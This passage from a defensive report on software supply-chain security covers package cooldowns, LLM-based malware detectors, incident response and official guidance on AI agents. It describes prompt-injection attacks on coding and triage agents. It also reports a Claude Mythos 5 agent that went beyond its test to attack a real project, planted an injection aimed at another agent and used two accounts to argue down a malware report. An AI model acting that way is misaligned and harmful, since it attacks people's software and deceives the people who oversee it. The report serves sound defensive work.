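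The attack on Microsoft's agent-framework gives a simple example. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* reports that the two malicious versions were available for about 31 and 8 minutes, and that the package gets about 6,900 downloads a day. A day has 1,440 minutes, so the expected number of downloads in those 39 minutes is:

6,900 × 39 / 1,440 ≈ 187

TechRadar's own estimate of 150 matches the first version alone. Both figures assume that every download fetches the newest version. If only 40 to 50% do, as PyPI estimated for LiteLLM, the number falls to between 75 and 94. A one-day cooldown would have prevented all of these downloads.

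More generally, let *d* be a package's downloads per minute, *t* the number of minutes that a malicious version is available, *u* the share of downloads that fetch the newest version, and *c* the share of those covered by a cooldown longer than *t*. The expected number of malicious downloads is:

*d* × *t* × *u* × (1 − *c*)

For LiteLLM in March, 1,700 × 152 × 0.46 gives about 119,000 downloads with no cooldowns. A one-day cooldown on half of those would have reduced the number to about 59,000.

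Cooldowns can also stop a worm. In the earlier model, each compromised publisher infected an average of *R* others. If *R* is 2 and 60% of publishers use a cooldown long enough for the registry to remove each release, *R* falls to 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 and the worm dies out. The remaining 40% benefit as well, because fewer publishers can infect them.

Most of the known malicious releases disappeared within a day:

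| Malicious release | Time available | Would one day have been enough? | Would seven days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework, November 2026 | 31 and 8 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 1 hour 40 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| Cline, February 2026 | About 8 hours | Yes | Yes |
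| PyTorch's test dependency, December 2022 | About 5 days | No | Yes |

The table includes only attacks that somebody discovered, so it probably makes cooldowns look better than they are. Malware that nobody notices for a month would get past all of these delays.

### What cooldowns cost

A cooldown delays security fixes too. Dependabot and Renovate, a similar service, exempt known security updates, and PyPI recommends pairing a cooldown with a scanner for vulnerable dependencies. But a cooldown would still delay a fix that maintainers release without announcing the flaw.

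Cooldowns also rely on somebody else finding the malware. A user discovered the March attack on LiteLLM because the malware crashed a computer. If every user had waited a day, that crash would have come a day later, possibly after many cooldowns had expired.

This objection is weaker when scanners find malware before users do. Upwind, a security company, says its scanner raised an alert about 11 minutes after the first malicious durabletask release. Three other companies caught the agent-framework attack. Scanners can check a new release immediately, so a cooldown gives them time to find malware without relying on someone becoming a victim first. But an alert doesn't remove a package. The durabletask attacker published two more versions after Upwind's alert.

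A developer, or an agent that can run any command, can override a cooldown with a single option. A company could enforce the delay more reliably on a server between its developers and the public registry.

### Mirrors, temporary machines and bills of materials

An internal mirror is a server that holds copies of approved packages, and a company's machines install only from there. In Help Net Security, Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, recommends mirrors along with build machines deleted after each job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a list of permitted internet addresses.

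A software bill of materials lists the components in a finished program with their versions. It doesn't block poisoned packages, but it lets a company quickly check whether it uses one. The list has to include indirect dependencies, because many projects received AsyncAPI's malicious package only through another tool that depended on it.

| Control | Where it would have helped | Where it would have failed |
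|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror | agent-framework, if nobody approved the new version within 39 minutes | Any attack, if the mirror copies new releases automatically |
| Temporary build machines | LiteLLM in March, by removing the background program that the malware installed | The theft of credentials during the job, and Cline's poisoned cache, which outlasted the machine |
| Credentials that expire within an hour | The reuse of stolen credentials days or weeks later | A worm that publishes within minutes |
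| List of permitted addresses | agent-framework, whose malware sent data to an outside collection service | The Red Hat malware, which could put stolen data in a public GitHub repository |
| Bill of materials | Finding affected programs after AsyncAPI | Preventing any of these attacks, or finding a build tool such as Trivy if the list covers only the finished program |

A package mirror can prolong an attack. If it copies a poisoned package before the registry removes the original, it may keep serving the copy until someone deletes it.

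### Language models as malware detectors

Quarantine and cooldowns both depend on detection, and researchers have tested whether language models can help. Their results use two measures. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are really malicious, and recall is the share of malicious packages that the detector flags. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

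*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with five prompt styles and up to three levels of randomness. The average F1 score ranged from 0.40 for a small Gemma model to 0.99 for GPT-4.1. The models rarely missed malware but raised many false alarms. Recall was below 0.5 in only 1.6% of the combinations of model, prompt and randomness, while precision was that low in 51%.

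The scores depended heavily on the randomness setting and the prompt. With one prompt, a Qwen coding model scored 0 at the lowest randomness setting and a perfect 1 at the highest. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the average score across models from 0.74 to 0.23.

The study collected 4,070 packages but tested detection on only one file from each of 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages. Missing one malicious package would lower recall by 10 percentage points. The harmless packages also had at most 260 lines of code, so the test provides little evidence about detecting a few malicious lines in a library as large as LiteLLM.

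Ryan and colleagues also asked the models to identify which suspicious behaviours each malicious package contained. The models' F1 score was 0.48, and they did worse on longer packages. The researchers recommend using models to choose packages for human review, not to explain what the malware does.

### MalTotal

*MALTOTAL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes MalTotal, a system that reduces how much code a model has to read. It first searches for operations that malware often needs, such as running commands, reading files or contacting a server. It then traces backwards to find the code that affects each operation, and the model judges only those extracts. In a test on 2,168 repositories, this reduced the model's cost from $86.25 to $5.19.

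MalTotal detected malicious packages with 95.7% precision and 96.9% recall in a test on 3,188 malicious and 3,256 harmless Python packages. On JavaScript packages, its precision was 93.3% and its recall was 88.9%. Some of the malware may have been in the model's training data, but recall was 92.6% on 130 malicious Python packages published after the model's release.

The researchers also ran MalTotal on about 120,000 GitHub repositories that an earlier study had singled out for suspicious popularity. It flagged 1,553, and people reviewed them all:

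| Result of the review | Repositories | Share of flags |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious and previously unknown | 564 | 36% |
| Openly labelled as security tools or malware collections | 487 | 31% |
| False alarms | 502 | 32% |

The model cost $338 for the whole search, excluding the reviewers' time. Nobody knows how many malicious repositories MalTotal missed, because the researchers reviewed only the ones it flagged. MalTotal also can't detect a harmless-looking package that installs a malicious dependency, because it examines only the package's own source code.

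### Why small error rates matter at registry scale

MalTotal's 95.7% precision came from a test in which about half the packages were malicious. From the published figures, it wrongly flagged about 139 of the 3,256 harmless packages, a false-positive rate of 4.3%. On a real registry, harmless packages are far more common. If *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *k* is the number of harmless packages for each malicious one, then:

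precision = *r* / (*r* + *f* × *k*)

Ryan and colleagues estimate that *k* is about 73 on PyPI. At that value, the same detector's precision falls to 0.969 / (0.969 + 0.043 × 73), or about 24%, so roughly three out of four flags would be false alarms.

The false-positive rate on GitHub was much lower, at about 0.4% of all the repositories searched. PyPI received 3.9 million new files in 2025, or about 10,700 a day. Even at that lower rate, a scanner that checked every file would raise about 45 false alarms a day, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 11 hours. At the higher rate of 4.3%, it would raise about 460 a day.

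A registry that quarantined flagged packages without reviewing them would block dozens of legitimate releases every day, possibly including urgent security fixes. Registries therefore need human reviewers or agreement between several independent reporters, and can't simply make their scanners more sensitive.

### Testing a package with the program that uses it

*Preflight* (Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks packages for one user's program instead of a whole registry. The system finds which parts of a package the program uses, and a language model writes small tests for those parts. The system runs the tests in a sandbox and records behaviour such as contacting a server or starting another program. It then compares the new version of the package with an older one and treats behaviour seen only in the new version as suspicious.

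The researchers tested Preflight on poisoned releases of four packages. It flagged Ultralytics and ctx, a small Python library. Loading either package would not have exposed the malicious code, because it ran only when a program called a particular function.

Preflight flagged LiteLLM 1.82.7 when tested with a program that runs the gateway as a server, but reported it as clean with one that only sends requests to models, because the second program never reached the malicious code. The clean verdict was correct for that program, but it could mislead a developer who later starts the server.

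Preflight also flagged durabletask, though for partly mistaken reasons. It counted three suspicious network addresses, but two belonged to the sandbox. Without them, its rules would have rated the package "suspicious" instead of "malicious".

None of 100 harmless packages triggered a false alarm. With a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. A 3% rate would be too high for PyPI but might be acceptable to a project that updates a few packages a week.

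### What to do after installing a poisoned package

Returning to a clean version isn't enough. The advice from Microsoft and StepSecurity suggests this order:

1. **Isolate the machine.** Disconnect it before running Python or pip again, since either could restart malware that uses a `.pth` file. Isolation should also come before revoking any tokens, because the Red Hat malware was another that could erase files in response.
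2. **Find every copy.** Check lock files, transitive dependencies, mirrors and package caches for the malicious version.
3. **Rebuild from a clean base.** This includes the saved images from which a company creates temporary build machines. Otherwise, each new machine could start with the malware already on it.
4. **Replace credentials from a clean machine.** Include every credential that the malware could have read, even if there is no sign that it did.
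5. **Cancel access that the attacker has already obtained.** This includes any new tokens that malware requested from cloud services, as the agent-framework malware tried to do. StepSecurity advises companies to review which workflows and machines may request tokens, and what those tokens allow.

The publisher also has to check its release process. ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen* reports that Microsoft closed agent-framework's repository as a precaution and in late November still couldn't say when it would reopen.

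Failing to revoke even one stolen credential can allow another attack. Weeks after the durabletask releases, an attacker compromised 73 of Microsoft's GitHub repositories, apparently with the same stolen credentials, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them*. Microsoft took repositories offline to investigate, which broke workflows at other companies that relied on one of its components.

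## Official guidance applied to one pipeline

Governments published several sets of advice on AI agents in 2026, none legally binding. Six security agencies from five countries wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The UK's NCSC, one of the six, later issued its own interim advice. In the US, the standards institute NIST and two security agencies wrote *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of the main risks, which the agencies cite.

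| Guidance | Date | Main audience | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption* | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | General advice, not legal advice |
| NCSC interim advice | 20 August 2026 | Organisations that build or run agents | Applies until formal guidance replaces it |
| *Key Practices* | 16 October 2026 | Organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary |
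| OWASP lists | 2025 and 2026 editions | Developers of AI applications | Industry reference |

A maintainer working alone isn't the main audience for any of these, and has to decide which parts are worth the effort.

### Joint guidance from six agencies

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released joint guidance on AI agents with the US National Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. The Canadian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), repeats this advice.

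ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend defending against prompt injection by ranking instructions by source, filtering inputs for malicious instructions and checking what tools return. They expect input controls to solve only part of the problem. They also want a person to approve actions that are hard to reverse, and they want the system's designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

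For dependencies, the agencies recommend trusted sources, a register of approved components, a software bill of materials, and a list of permitted tools and versions. They warn that AI agents that load new packages while running are more exposed to untrusted code. This is the most direct advice about agents installing packages in the two documents that CISA and the NSA helped write. It doesn't cover install hooks, lock files or cooldowns.

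### The NCSC's advice

The NCSC wrote its August advice after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. Mascellino (2026), in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, reports that the NCSC advises organisations not to rely solely on safeguards built into a model or harness. The NCSC also advises giving each agent its own identity, short-lived credentials where possible, and network access only to what it needs. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* reports that agents should always run in a sandbox, whereas Mascellino describes this as advice for higher-risk uses.

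The first step is to decide how much autonomy an agent needs. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) distinguishes agents that only suggest actions, agents that act with a person's approval, and agents that act alone. In the example project, the review agent only suggests actions, while the triage agent acts alone. The coding agent on the laptop could be any of the three, depending on its settings.

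Earlier NCSC guidance covers dependencies in general terms. It advises organisations to understand their third-party components, models, tools and integrations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

The NCSC's most specific advice on injection is in David C's December 2025 post, which rejected the comparison with SQL injection. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The post also advises caution about filters that look for known attack phrases and products that claim to stop prompt injection completely. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

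### Whether prompt injection counts as an incident

The October document applies to present-day AI, despite its title. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI. NIST, NSA and CISA define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's limits or security measures.

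National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that actions caused by prompt injection don't count as uninstructed. A footnote in the original document confirms this, classing them as "instructed actions" because an adversary directed the agent. They are therefore "not treated as the primary cause" of a control incident.

Under this definition, the attack on Cline would not be a control incident if the planted issue title caused it, but it would still be a cybersecurity incident under an older US definition. Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project fits the new definition because nobody had told the model to attack anything outside its test.

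That attack also shows how the two categories can overlap. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the model targeted the developer's Claude Code agent by hiding a prompt injection in an issue on another of the developer's projects. If Claude Code had obeyed, its actions would probably have counted as instructed, even though the instruction came from an agent acting on its own.

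A maintainer who finds an unexpected release won't know at first whether planted text caused it, so the early response should be the same either way. Much of the October document is useful in both cases. It recommends limiting each agent's access, using machines only once where possible, and building a way to stop an agent quickly. It also predicts that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes. National Law Review's summary of the later practices includes keeping evidence, revoking any credentials the agent accessed, and rebuilding from verified copies before a restart. The document refers readers to established guidance on supply-chain risk for dependencies.

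NIST may cover prompt injection in a different document, its main guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to update the guide and is considering a section on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems.

According to National Law Review, courts and others are likely to use the voluntary practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. The publication also calls them the first government effort to advise designers and deployers on the risks of agents, but the joint guidance came out more than five months earlier.

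### The OWASP lists

OWASP has one list of risks for language-model applications and another for agents. Prompt injection ranks first on the language-model list, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026). ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend OWASP's work for planning against likely attacks, but warn that the language-model list may miss some attacks that affect only agents. A ranking of risks can help a maintainer notice a problem, but it doesn't show which fix to make first.

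### Where the advice agrees and differs

The three government documents all recommend least privilege, isolation, restricted network access, monitoring and a way to stop the agent. The joint guidance also recommends that agents have no write access to logs, and the October practices include keeping a record of rejected tool calls. David C adds that failed calls may reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack. Participants in a NIST workshop warned that ordinary security monitoring can miss prompt injection, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

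The three sets of guidance give human approval different roles. The joint guidance requires it before any high-impact action. The NCSC's advice ties oversight to the level of risk and allows for agents that act alone. Under the October practices, as summarised by National Law Review, an organisation's leaders accept the risk before a test starts or resumes, and software automatically shuts down misbehaving agents.

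The joint guidance recommends filters without discussing adaptive attacks, while David C emphasises limits that don't depend on a model. The evidence from adaptive attacks favours David C's approach.

The joint guidance doesn't mention instruction files in a stranger's pull request, the events that start a workflow, or caches shared between jobs, which were among the weaknesses that mattered most in experiments and incidents. It illustrates risks with invented scenarios but includes no measurements of how well its recommendations work. Some of the recommendations also assume a large organisation. For example, a maintainer working alone can't divide duties among several people.

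The guidance offers less help to the victims of other people's agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the October practices leave them exposed. The practices ask operators to notify affected parties and share timelines with them, but a maintainer may have to deal with a malicious pull request before the agent's operator notices anything. The NCSC's advice to make an agent's activity easy to trace to its operator would help in that case.

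### What to change in the example project

The maintainer should first consider whether the triage agent is worth keeping. ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest looking at lower-risk alternatives to agents, including dropping tasks of little value. Sorting by hand would eliminate the agent's risk, and would take about eight hours a year if the library receives 500 issues, pull requests and comments in that time and each takes one minute.

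If the maintainer keeps all three agents, this order starts with the changes that bring the most benefit for the effort involved. The order is a judgement, because the experiments used different agents and attacks.

| Order | Where | Change | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage agent | Remove command-line access; allow it only to label the issue that started it | Almost none | Incident: Cline |
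| 2 | Release job | Use trusted publishing, delete old upload tokens, and share no cache or environment with other jobs | Setup time and slower builds | Incidents: Cline, LiteLLM, Ultralytics |
| 3 | Review agent | Don't save the access token at checkout | One line in the workflow | Experiment: GitInject |
| 4 | Review agent | Restrict its tools and remove outsiders' instruction files | Some legitimate reviews fail | Experiment: GitInject |
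| 5 | Laptop, tests and release job | Pin dependencies by hash and wait a week before using new releases | Later bug fixes | Incidents: LiteLLM, agent-framework |
| 6 | All four | List every credential and how to revoke it | A few hours | Incidents: Cline, LiteLLM |
| 7 | Laptop | Keep publishing rights and an employer's credentials out of the coding agent's account | Switching accounts for some work | Incidents: CanisterWorm, ChainDrop |
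| 8 | Review agent | Read outsiders' code before merging, whatever the agent reports | Time on every pull request | Experiment: GitInject; incident: Mythos 5 |
| 9 | Release job | Approve each release by hand | Time on every release | Expert judgement |
| 10 | Laptop | Run the coding agent in a sandbox with a list of permitted internet addresses | Regular upkeep | Expert judgement |
| 11 | Triage and review agents | Log all tool calls and cap spending on the model key | Storage and occasional interruptions | Expert judgement |
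| 12 | Triage and review agents | Add a prompt-injection classifier | Fees and false alarms | Experiments: weak against adaptive attacks |

The first two changes stop an attacker from using an issue title to compromise a published release, which would probably be the worst outcome for the library's users. Under David C's rule, the triage agent shouldn't even label issues, because the strangers who write the issues aren't allowed to label them. An exception seems reasonable because the maintainer can easily reverse a wrong label.

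In the GitInject tests, changes 3 and 4 together stopped most attacks, but not a manipulated review or the billing attack. Change 8 deals with the manipulated review, and the spending cap in change 11 would limit the bill. The researchers didn't test a cap, but the joint guidance recommends limiting the resources an agent can use.

The wait in change 5 should have an exception for known security fixes. A one-day wait would delay ordinary fixes less and would still have been long enough to avoid most of the known attacks.

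The Mythos 5 incident shows why change 8 is worth the time. SC Media reports that Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the pull request contained malware. Two accounts run by the model argued back, and Demir began to doubt the finding. Demir ran the code in a sandbox, used Claude to help evaluate it and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request. This single case suggests that a maintainer should settle such a dispute by testing the code rather than by counting the accounts on each side.

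Change 9 is less certain to work. In the second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the attacker used one engineer's stolen token to start the malicious release and another's to approve it. In the example project, the same person writes and approves the code, so an attacker who takes over the maintainer's account might be able to do both. A second maintainer would help more, if the project could find one.

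The laptop is the hardest part to bring into line with the official advice. A coding agent that reads strangers' issues and can use all the maintainer's credentials isn't doing a low-risk task. Changes 7 and 10 reduce what the agent can access, but it can still write malicious code that the maintainer later merges. Sandboxing comes late in the order because it needs upkeep, although the laptop's credentials could be valuable enough to justify doing it sooner. A maintainer whose laptop can also access an employer's systems should probably start with sandboxing.

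A classifier comes last because it would add little protection. Even at the rate of attacks on Gemini CLI's repository, the example library would face only about one attack every four years, and a skilled attacker could probably get past the classifier. False alarms would be manageable. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, the library would get about five false alarms a year, which one person could easily check.
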